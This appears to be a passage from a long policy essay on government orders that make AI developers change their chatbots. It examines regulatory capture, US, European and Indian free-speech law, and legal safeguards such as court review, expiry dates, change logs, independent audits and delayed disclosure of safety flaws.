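Masnick (2026), like other critics, accuses Anthropic of asking the government for a "regulatory moat". He also notes that investors who had warned that President Biden would shut down powerful models stayed quiet or approved when the Trump administration did so.

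A good rule can also benefit companies that already follow it, so a company's profit from a rule does not prove capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has proposed a stricter test, in which anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's actions plausibly caused the move.

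Useful evidence of capture in AI regulation would include text from company drafts appearing in the final rule, exemptions that fit one firm's product, or small competitors closing without any measurable gain in safety. In China, some leading developers helped draft the test that their competitors must pass. That gave them an opportunity for capture, but the case would meet Carpenter's standard only if the finished test favoured their methods over equally safe ones.

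Officials can also use these powers for their own benefit. Signs of this can be found in who gains from the orders, when they are issued, and whether the stated grounds fit the material. In March 2025, Turkish police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdoğan's leading rival. The authorities slowed X, WhatsApp and several other services across the city for about 42 hours. Within days, judges blocked 985 X accounts, including those of student groups and women's organisations, on grounds of security and public order. Some posts may have called for violence, but given the timing and the range of accounts, the blocks were more likely meant to protect the government.

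The Turkish orders that suppressed stories about politicians and friendly companies suggest that the two kinds of capture can work together. A government that wanted a chatbot not to discuss a scandal could offer its developer a contract or lenient enforcement, and both would benefit from keeping the deal secret. To detect it, investigators would need records of the company's dealings with officials as well as the model's answers, ideally with dates that show which changed first.

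## What limits do free-speech and human-rights law set?

If a government orders a company to change its chatbot, the company can ask a court to cancel the order, and in some countries its users can too. No country's highest court seems to have ruled on an order to change an AI model, so judges would have to reason from cases about books, newspapers and websites. American judges would first have to decide whether the order restricts speech at all. European judges extend free-speech protection more readily but also accept more restrictions on speech.

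### Orders that forbid speech in advance

American courts presume that an official order forbidding speech in advance, known as a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a judge had used a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" papers to shut down a newspaper that accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the law, reasoning that defamed officials can sue afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country.

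The government has occasionally won. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another paper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order.

An order that a chatbot must never repeat a claim looks like a prior restraint, because it covers answers the chatbot has not yet given. Some American courts let a judge forbid someone to repeat a statement after a trial has found it defamatory. But the Hamburg court acted against Grok at a preliminary stage, which an American judge would probably have refused to do.

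*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the US government could probably require a licence before a developer releases a model or sells access to it, if Congress passed a law authorising this. The paper treats such a licence as an "administrative" prior restraint, like the permits that film censors once issued. Courts accept these restraints if the licensing body has clear standards and decides promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic would do badly by this measure, since it took effect at once and Commerce set no criteria for reimposing the controls.

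Mark and Scher also argue that a licence might not need all these protections if its safety tests were "content-neutral", meaning concerned with what a model does and not the ideas it expresses. This is the weakest part of their argument, as they partly concede, because testers judge a chatbot by its words, and safety training can shift its political answers by accident. Both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of AI, Scher at the same institute as Barnett, but they openly acknowledge obstacles, including that American rule-making may be too slow for AI.

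### Pressure on a middleman

Officials can also restrict speech by pressuring the company that distributes it. In the 1950s Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from obscene books. The commission could not ban anything. It sent a distributor lists of books it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the books, and he stopped selling them. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. The publishers brought the case, although the commission had threatened only their distributor.

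The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but may not use public power to coerce them into doing so. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone and authority, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. In 2025 an appeals court still shielded Vullo from damages because it found the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

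A developer that receives a threat therefore has a good claim, but its users may be unable to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that they lacked standing (the right to bring the case), because they had not shown that officials' requests, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused particular removals, or that they were likely to be harmed this way again. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

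A chatbot user would find this even harder to show. The Rhode Island commission named the books in writing, but a user who notices that a chatbot has become evasive about a minister has no such list. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, everyone knew that the White House had asked it to, but OpenAI called the restriction voluntary. Even when a company sues and the court has a full record, judges can disagree about an official's motive, as the two courts did over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

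### Is forced retraining compelled speech?

The First Amendment also stops the government from making people say things. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), a designer who opposed same-sex marriage feared that Colorado's anti-discrimination law would require her to make wedding websites for gay couples. The Supreme Court held that the state could not force her to create an expressive work with a message she rejected.

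Özden, a law student at the time, applies this to the Pentagon dispute in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*. Anthropic trains Claude on a long document of values that its staff wrote, which it calls a constitution, and its engineers then make many judgements, such as whether the model refuses too much or sounds too preachy. Özden argues that writing the document and training a model on it are both expressive, so an order to replace the values would compel speech even if Claude's answers were nobody's speech. A brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others had argued that the answers were protected. Özden points out that under that theory the government might still force a company to retrain a model and hand over the weights, because the government would then be running it.

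Özden's argument fits an order to retrain a model better than it fits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Özden assumes that Anthropic could satisfy the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's values, but the dispute was over two contract clauses, which the company could have deleted without retraining the model. In *303 Creative*, both sides had agreed that the websites were expressive, and no government would agree to that about a model. Özden also compares a model's weights to the code of a website, which carries the designer's message, but Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, because they are machine instructions and people don't use them to exchange ideas. They think it probably does protect the training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss.

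If Özden is right, some sensible safety rules would also be hard to defend in court. A law against training civilian robots to kill would have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law, which requires a rule to serve a compelling public interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to. Özden answers that legislators can regulate the result instead. A law forbidding civilian robots to kill would let the maker choose between new training, a filter and a mechanical limit. By the same reasoning, a government that orders a company to stop its chatbot from producing something has a stronger legal case than one that dictates the values in the chatbot's training. But a filter requirement still restricts content if the chatbot's answers are speech.

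### A product without a speaker

The opposing view is that a chatbot's answers are the output of a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of intimate exchanges with one of its chatbots. Her lawyers argued that words are speech only if a human means to say something with them. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes the precedent they used, in which an appeals court declined to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a talking cat.

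In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage", and let product-defect claims proceed. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. OpenAI is now raising a First Amendment defense in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

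The product view works well for faults such as a missing age check, but badly as a general rule. If the output is nobody's speech, an order to make a chatbot praise the president is constitutionally no different from an order to fit a car with better brakes. In *AI and the First Amendment*, the lawyer Barthold (2026) argues that the output is speech, and gives the danger of government control over answers as a main reason.

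*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives that side some support. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms remove and rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for fuller analysis, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere to impose its own idea of ideological balance. A developer could cite this against an order to make its chatbot "balanced". However, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether a choice that a company leaves to an AI tool still expresses any person's view. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose drew a narrower line, holding that the First Amendment protects a platform when it blocks posts but not when it recommends them, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly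 criticised the ruling.

### The user's right to receive answers

A chatbot's users have free-speech rights even if the chatbot has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver any "communist political propaganda" sent to them from abroad. The senders were foreign governments whose own rights were doubtful, so the case rested on the recipients' rights. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, though she declined to call that output speech.

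Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, argues that courts should start from this right. They would ask whether the text means something to its reader, without needing a theory of the machine. The risk is that companies could use their customers' rights to defeat every rule about chatbots. Dobson Santiago would therefore exclude a system's functional design from this protection, but admits that design and output are sometimes the same thing. If a chatbot keeps a lonely teenager talking by sending manipulative messages, for example, the defect is the messages themselves. Florida's request that a court limit ChatGPT's use of the first person is also hard to classify as design or output.

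The user's right is probably the strongest argument in American law against an order about political answers, because it does not depend on whether weights are expressive or whether a company meant every sentence its model produces. It helps users less in getting into court, because under *Murthy* they must still show that the government caused the change.

### What courts decided in 2026

Courts have mostly avoided these questions. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI had argued that the state was trying to influence its models' views indirectly. Bernal found nothing in the law that regulates what a model says, according to extracts reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He treated the summary as commercial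 information for consumers, which states can more easily require companies to disclose. His reasoning would not help a government that wanted to change a model's answers. xAI has appealed.

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August makes AI companies liable for up to $500,000 per violation if they let users create realistic nude pictures of identifiable people. xAI had sued five days earlier. On 4 September a federal judge declined to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). By then xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota (Ticong (2026), *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*). On 2 October an appeals court suspended the law during the appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's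 AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)).

xAI has made an argument closer to Özden's against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, which it calls an effort to build "the State's preferred views" into them (Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026)). The Justice Department joined that case on the company's side, but on the ground of equal treatment and not free speech.

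### The three-part test in Europe and international law

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects the right to receive information as well as to share it. So does Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have ratified, though China has signed but not ratified it. Any restriction must pass three tests under both treaties.

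1. Legality. A law must authorise the restriction, and must be clear enough for people to foresee how officials will apply it. India's 2024 advisory on "under-tested" models would probably have failed here.
2. Legitimate aim. The restriction must serve a purpose on a fixed list, such as national security, public order, health or the reputation of others. China's ban on harming the nation's image has no obvious place on it.
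3. Necessity. The restriction must answer a real need and go no further than that need requires. A court will ask whether something milder would have worked.

*Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) applied these tests to a block that affected someone it was not aimed at. Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student, kept his academic work on Google Sites, a free service for building web pages. In 2009 a Turkish court tried to block another user's page there for insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The telecoms authority said it could not block that page alone, so the court blocked all of Google Sites. The European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that this violated Article 10. Turkish law did not authorise blocking a whole host, and the Turkish judges had not considered a narrower measure or the effect on other users.

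An order that forces a chatbot to refuse every question about the deputy mayor, to suppress one false story, would repeat that mistake. The case is harder if the authority orders only the story removed and a cautious company blocks the rest, because the state can blame the company. A user would also have to show a serious personal loss. In 2014 the Strasbourg court rejected a man's complaint about blocks on two music sites, partly because he could find music elsewhere, but in 2015 it accepted a complaint from law academics who used YouTube in their work. Someone who can switch to another chatbot may look more like the music listener. Yıldırım also waited more than three years for his judgment, during which a developer might replace its model several times.

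### India's conditions

India's constitution allows only "reasonable restrictions" on speech, for purposes it lists. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law against "grossly offensive" online messages because it was vague and covered lawful opinion. The judges explained that discussion and advocacy, however unpopular, can be restricted only when they amount to incitement.

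The same judgment upheld the blocking power in section 69A because it is subject to three conditions. The central government must be satisfied that the block is necessary, the reason must be one of the constitution's listed purposes, and officials must record their reasons in writing so that someone can challenge them in a High Court. The Court also limited section 79(3)(b), so that a platform need act only on a court order or an official notice, and the notice must relate to one of the same purposes.

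In practice the protection is weaker. The recorded reasons are confidential, so many of the people who would want to challenge them cannot see them, and the Karnataka judge who upheld the Sahyog portal considered that *Shreya Singhal* dealt with older rules. The rules also let a poster respond, but a chatbot's answer has no author to notify. The developer could ask for a hearing, but a foreign developer might not be able to rely on the constitutional right to free speech, so an Indian user might have to bring that claim.

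### Three invented orders

A government order requiring a company to stop its chatbot from helping people make nerve agents would probably survive a legal challenge everywhere. Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat even weapons instructions as speech and apply strict scrutiny, but they point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban training for terrorist groups, even training in settling disputes peacefully, without proof of a planned attack. In Europe the aim is plainly legitimate, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges its members to outlaw such help. In India the order would fall under the state-security ground for restricting speech.

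The uncertainty is mostly about the order's wording. Nerve agents are chemically related to many pesticides, so a badly worded order would also block answers to farmers and to doctors treating poisoning. An American judge might instead apply Stewart's much stricter test from the Pentagon Papers case, especially if the information was already in libraries. *Holder* also concerned help given to listed terrorist groups, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about sarin are students or just curious. And if rival models still gave the same help, the company could argue that the order achieved nothing.

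An order that a model stop criticising a minister should fail in all of these legal systems. In the United States it would favour one viewpoint, which courts almost never allow. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), a case about a journalist convicted of defaming the chancellor, the Strasbourg court held that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private citizens. Under *Shreya Singhal*, criticism that does not incite anyone is lawful.

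A judge might never see such an order, because a minister can phone the company instead. An American government might also argue that a chatbot's criticism has no speaker. It could get some of what it wants by choosing what its own chatbot says, which it may generally do, or by setting conditions in procurement contracts, which are harder to challenge than an order that binds the whole market.

If, a month before an election, the government ordered a chatbot to stop making "disputed" claims about the last election, such as that it was rigged, American courts would probably strike the order down. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, and refused to treat false statements as generally outside the First Amendment. A rule against giving voters the wrong polling date would be much more likely to survive,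 because it is narrow and anyone can check the date. The main problem with the order is the word "disputed", because a government that had lost an argument about the last election could use the same order to stop a chatbot from saying the result was fair.

In Europe, the outcome would depend on who decided and how clearly false the claim was. Since 2018, French judges have been able to order a stop to the mass, deliberate and automated spread of misleading claims in the three months before a national vote, and must rule within 48 hours. France's Constitutional Council accepted this only for claims that are manifestly false. Such a court order might survive at the European Court of Human Rights, but a ministry's order against a disputed claim probably would not. In India, the Bombay High Court in 2024 struck down a rule that let the government's own fact-checking unit label news about the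 government as false, which suggests that a similar order would fail there too.

Timing could matter as much as the legal tests. In February 2026 a US appeals court left in force a Minnesota ban on AI-generated videos meant to influence elections because the lawmaker challenging it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). A developer that receives an order a month before a vote would have to sue within days, and the vote could still be over before an appeals court ruled.

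## Which safeguards against abuse can be built into the law?

A developer that receives an unlawful order a month before an election may not win its case until after the vote. Legislators can lower that risk by writing limits into the law that creates the power. Eight kinds of limit recur in existing laws and in proposals for AI. Governments have issued few formal orders about models, so most of the evidence comes from orders to platforms and from related fields such as surveillance and pollution control.

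### Narrow grounds

A narrow legal ground stops an official from using a safety power against criticism. The EU's nudification ban, for example, cannot be read to cover a chatbot's answer about a minister's expenses. Europe's power to order terrorist content removed within one hour is also fairly narrow, and it led X to remove only a handful of accounts and posts in a year.

Narrowing the legal grounds for an order doesn't help much if broader grounds remain available. After Turkey's Constitutional Court struck down the power to block stories that violated "personality rights", officials and their friends relied on national security instead. American law has the same problem, because Congress could write a careful statute on AI models and still leave in place the export-control rules that the Commerce Department used in June 2026.

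That directive had no published criteria, so officials could change their demands as they went. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the White House at first told *WIRED* it would let Anthropic's models return only if the company guaranteed that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. Two weeks later, Commerce began restoring access without that guarantee.

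### Written reasons

If officials write down their reasons when they act, they will find it harder to invent a better justification later. Judge Lin compared the government's arguments in court with the Pentagon's memo on Anthropic and saw that the arguments had changed. The D.C. Circuit upheld a related exclusion, so a written record does not settle a case, but it gave both courts specific reasons to examine.

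India requires written reasons for blocking orders but keeps them confidential. The Supreme Court upheld the blocking power partly on the condition that reasons be recorded. By 2018, the government had blocked the Dowry Calculator, a satirical website run by Tanul Thakur, and the ministry would not show him the order. He had to sue, and in May 2022, almost four years after the block, the Delhi High Court told the ministry to give him a copy and a hearing.

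### Review by a court

Requiring a judge's approval prevents the official who wants an order from also deciding whether it is lawful. British and EU law require a regulator to get a court order before cutting off a platform. In June 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a rule that gave websites one hour to remove terrorist or child abuse material at the authorities' demand. The Council objected that the administration alone would have decided what was illegal, and that a website could not have got a court ruling within the hour.

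How much a court helps depends on whether the judge is independent and hears both sides. Turkish judges approved many of the blocks described earlier. In the Wakeley case, Justice Kennett granted an injunction before X could argue its case properly, and refused to extend it after X had done so. The judge, the law and the video were the same both times, so hearing X's arguments may have changed the outcome, though this is only one case.

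Developers also need to be able to undo an ordered change if they win in court. The EU's rules on terrorist content require platforms to keep what they remove for six months, so that they can restore it after a successful appeal. A law on models would need a similar rule for old weights, because a developer that deletes them after retraining a chatbot under an order cannot restore the earlier version if a judge later cancels the order.

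### Expiry dates

An expiry date stops an emergency measure from becoming permanent by neglect. The EU's crisis measures for large platforms last three months and an Irish blocking order lasts 28 days, though both can be extended.

An expiry date is a weak safeguard if officials can keep renewing the order. In 2020, after the Supreme Court ruled against indefinite internet shutdowns, the Indian government capped each shutdown order at 15 days. But in 2023 the state of Manipur kept mobile internet off for most of seven months by issuing one order after another. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979. An expiry date is probably a better safeguard when someone other than the issuing official must approve the extension on fresh evidence, as a judge does in Ireland.

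The type of change to the model also matters, because a company can switch off a filter on the day an order expires, but refusals trained into the weights stay until somebody trains them out.

### Notice and publication

Notifying people of a change that affects them lets them object. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that restricts a post on its own initiative must send the poster a statement of reasons. Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, used this rule after X made his account harder to find because he had shared an article criticising an EU proposal on child abuse material. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court held that X had not given him specific enough reasons.

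Online platforms also send these statements to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. It is probably the largest public record of moderation decisions, but its quality is uneven. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci's *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023) compared 353 million records, submitted by eight large social networks in the database's first hundred days, with the companies' own transparency reports. It found many inconsistencies, most of all in X's data. *Automated Transparency* (2024), by Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, studied 131 million statements from one month and concluded that the form lets platforms choose how much to reveal.

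The database has a more basic gap as a safeguard against government abuse, because the article that requires statements of reasons exempts orders from authorities. The poster should still hear about such an order by another route, but the public usually sees only totals in each company's report. The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine does not seem to help, because the duty to give reasons applies to services that store users' content, so a changed answer would produce no statement.

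Lumen, an archive at Harvard University, holds individual takedown demands, which lets researchers find problems that totals would not reveal. Google and other companies send it copies of demands, and Google's search pages link to them where it has removed a result. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), used the archive to check a sample from 108 million copyright requests. About 4% of the requests targeted material that did not match the work in question, and nearly 30% raised some doubt about their validity. The law professor Eugene Volokh found dozens of forged court orders in the archive.

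Lumen has also exposed government orders. In April 2021 Twitter sent it an Indian government order to withhold about 50 tweets, many of which criticized the government's handling of Covid-19. Reporters learned of the order from the archive. But companies contribute voluntarily, and Twitter stopped in 2023.

The companies' reports are less useful for checking individual decisions. Meta's count of 5.44 million restrictions in India shows that something changed in 2026, but not which posts were lawful. A duty to publish can also fail if nobody enforces it. India's Supreme Court told governments in 2020 to publish their shutdown orders, but a parliamentary committee found in 2021 that neither responsible ministry kept a central record of shutdowns.

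Some orders contain details that officials should withhold. Legislators could apply to orders a sensible rule for developers' safety reports from a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Under that rule, the developer may remove only what it must, such as trade secrets and security details, and has to state what kind of information it removed. An outside evaluator sees the full text and comments publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate.

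### Equal treatment and independent findings

A law could guard against favouritism by requiring the government to treat comparable models alike. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the government's standard, if applied to the whole industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Under an equal-treatment rule, Commerce would have had to show how Fable 5 differed from GPT-5.5 or send OpenAI a letter too. Commerce could have pointed out that Fable's safeguards held back much stronger abilities, but it did not have to explain the difference in public.

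Such a rule requires someone to test what the models can do, and it matters who chooses and pays the tester. The best evidence comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired their own auditors. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most, and measuring smoke is easier than measuring a model's ability to hack. The results are still a strong reason to be wary of audits that companies buy for themselves.

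Requiring an independent finding also guards against abuse by officials. Commerce's own testers reportedly thought highly of Fable's safeguards. If the law had required their written findings before the directive, Commerce would have had to explain why it was going further than those findings supported.

### What would transparency mean for a model?

To notice a change in a chatbot, outsiders need to know what the company told the model to do, what the company changed and when, and whether the model's answers also changed.

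Some of the first kind of information is already public. Anthropic and xAI publish their chatbots' system prompts, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document of behaviour rules for its models. Within days of Grok praising Hitler, reporters used xAI's published prompts to find the instruction behind it. But companies publish this information by choice, and a prompt doesn't reveal the safety classifiers around the model or the examples used to train it, so a company could hide a change there.

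No country seems to require a log of changes that a company made at a government's request. The closest example is probably Meta's note on what it did to Threads in Vietnam. A useful entry would give the date, the authority, the legal basis, the kind of change, the countries affected, the expiry date and the model versions before and after. The log would have to cover requests as well as orders, or officials could avoid it by phoning the company. A company that depends on the government might omit a request, so the law should make the agency keep a matching log. Comparing the two would reveal any entry missing from one. Secrecy laws, such as the one behind Britain's notice to Apple, would block some entries unless legislators amended them.

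Repeated tests can catch changes that are missing from the logs. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 the same 100 sensitive questions in March and in June. It answered 21% of them directly in March and 5% in June. They could make the comparison because OpenAI kept dated versions available. The test could not show the reason for the drop, and the most likely explanation is OpenAI's own safety work.

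A university or a large newspaper could afford to test a chatbot for changes on 1,000 subjects. In the earlier example, about 400 answers before and after a change were enough to show that a chatbot had begun to mention the deputy mayor's court case less often. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm on each subject, a tester watching 1,000 subjects would get about 50 false alarms per round even if nothing had changed. Cutting the risk of any false alarm across the whole set to 5% takes about 1,200 answers per subject, or 1.2 million per round. At one cent per answer, each round would cost $12,000.

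She should ask the same questions about other deputy mayors. If the chatbot becomes vaguer about all of them, the company has probably updated its model. If it becomes vaguer about only one in the week after an entry in the log, she has reason to investigate. She would also need to use ordinary accounts, so that the company could not recognise her and give her different answers. The law would have to protect her from being banned for automated use.

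### When the reason is itself dangerous

Suppose the government learns that one odd sentence in a prompt makes a popular model write working attack code. A public order that explained this in full would reveal the sentence to criminals before the developer had fixed the model.

The need to keep dangerous techniques secret does limit what the government can publish, but less than officials tend to suggest. Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic four days after it arrived, and it did not describe Amazon's technique. Commerce could have released the letter on the first day, with the legal basis and the conditions for lifting the controls, and kept the technique secret. There is also little reason to hide the technique from the developer, which has to repair the fault, but Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence.

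One option is to publish the technique itself later, as software security researchers have done with flaws for years. Google's Project Zero gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and in 2021 companies took 52 days on average to do so. The deadline pushes the company to act, and everyone knows when they will be able to check the claim. Anthropic needed about two weeks for its new classifier, so 90 days would have been ample.

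A fixed disclosure date works badly if nobody can repair the weakness. It works worst for an open-weight model, because the flaw remains in every downloaded copy. Somebody then has to decide how long the secrecy lasts, which leads to the other option, closed review by a court or agency that sees everything.

Court approval can be a weaker safeguard when judges hear only from the government, as they normally do in the American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance. That court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. The rejection rate understates the judges' scrutiny, since they had substantial changes made to about a quarter of the applications in one three-month period of 2013. But in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the department's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser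 to the Trump campaign, and no opponent had been in court to point them out.

A reviewing agency may also have its own interests. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a Senate bill, S.5061, that would require frontier model developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models. The agency has the expertise, but it also attacks foreign computer systems, and it was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was excluding the company.

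Delayed disclosure is a better default than closed review, because outsiders cannot check whether a closed reviewer was honest and diligent. If secrecy has to last longer, the court should appoint a lawyer with security clearance to argue against the government, as British courts do in some national-security cases. The government could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed evidence on the day of the order. The fingerprint would not reveal the evidence, but it would no longer match if officials altered the evidence before releasing it.

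### Amodei's proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei calls for a law that would let the US government block unsafe models. He bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test the most capable systems, and the government could stop or reverse a release. The power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Amodei also asks for protection against political favouritism.

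Anthropic's framework supplies the details. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. An agency could act on four listed violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports.
2. The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
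3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use.

The framework pairs these powers with several of the safeguards above. The agency might have to sue instead of acting alone. In an imminent danger it could act first, but the measure would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. The agency could rely only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and a developer could get a fast hearing before a judge. The June directive would not have met most of these conditions.

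The main weakness is that the framework in effect lets legislators "mix and match" these protections. Congress could adopt the power to block and leave out the role of the courts. Because the agency can't act on its own judgement, the government would also be unable to act if a careless evaluator missed a danger. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random in high-stakes cases, much like the Gujarat trial.

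*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, goes further and sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the industry's overall pace. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block training and internal use as well as releases, subject to "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The grounds are also wider than in Amodei's June version, which is safer in this respect. Tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks", a phrase that could include almost anything.

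OpenAI published a milder plan eight days before Anthropic's. Its evaluator cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This leaves less room for abuse but also gives less protection against a dangerous model.

### Is the plan regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who had defended the June directive, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In remarks quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that assessments and audits are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now building.

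The objection is economically sound, since fixed testing costs weigh most on small companies. But the June thresholds would exempt start-ups altogether, so the objection applies better to medium-sized rivals than to the small firms Sacks has in mind. It would be much stronger if Congress dropped the thresholds, and the November principles leave open whether they would stay.

VandeHei and Allen give a different reply, that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and modify. This answers Sacks on safety but makes his point about cost harder to dismiss. A law that exempts small developers does not cover some dangerous models, but including those developers favours the largest companies. It might be better to exempt small companies except when their models have dangerous abilities. Anthropic's framework mentions a capability threshold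 as a later possibility.

Some critics who want more regulation are also suspicious of Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it and preparing to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Amodei also writes that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. His interest in the outcome is a good reason to have others draft the bill. It is a weak argument against a court hearing or an equal-treatment rule, because these would protect his competitors as much as Anthropic.

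### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises to legal safeguards. On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and independent board members oversee the whole process. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

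It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce timetables for their technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls. The White House says companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish.

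The companies choose and pay these auditors, the same arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair.

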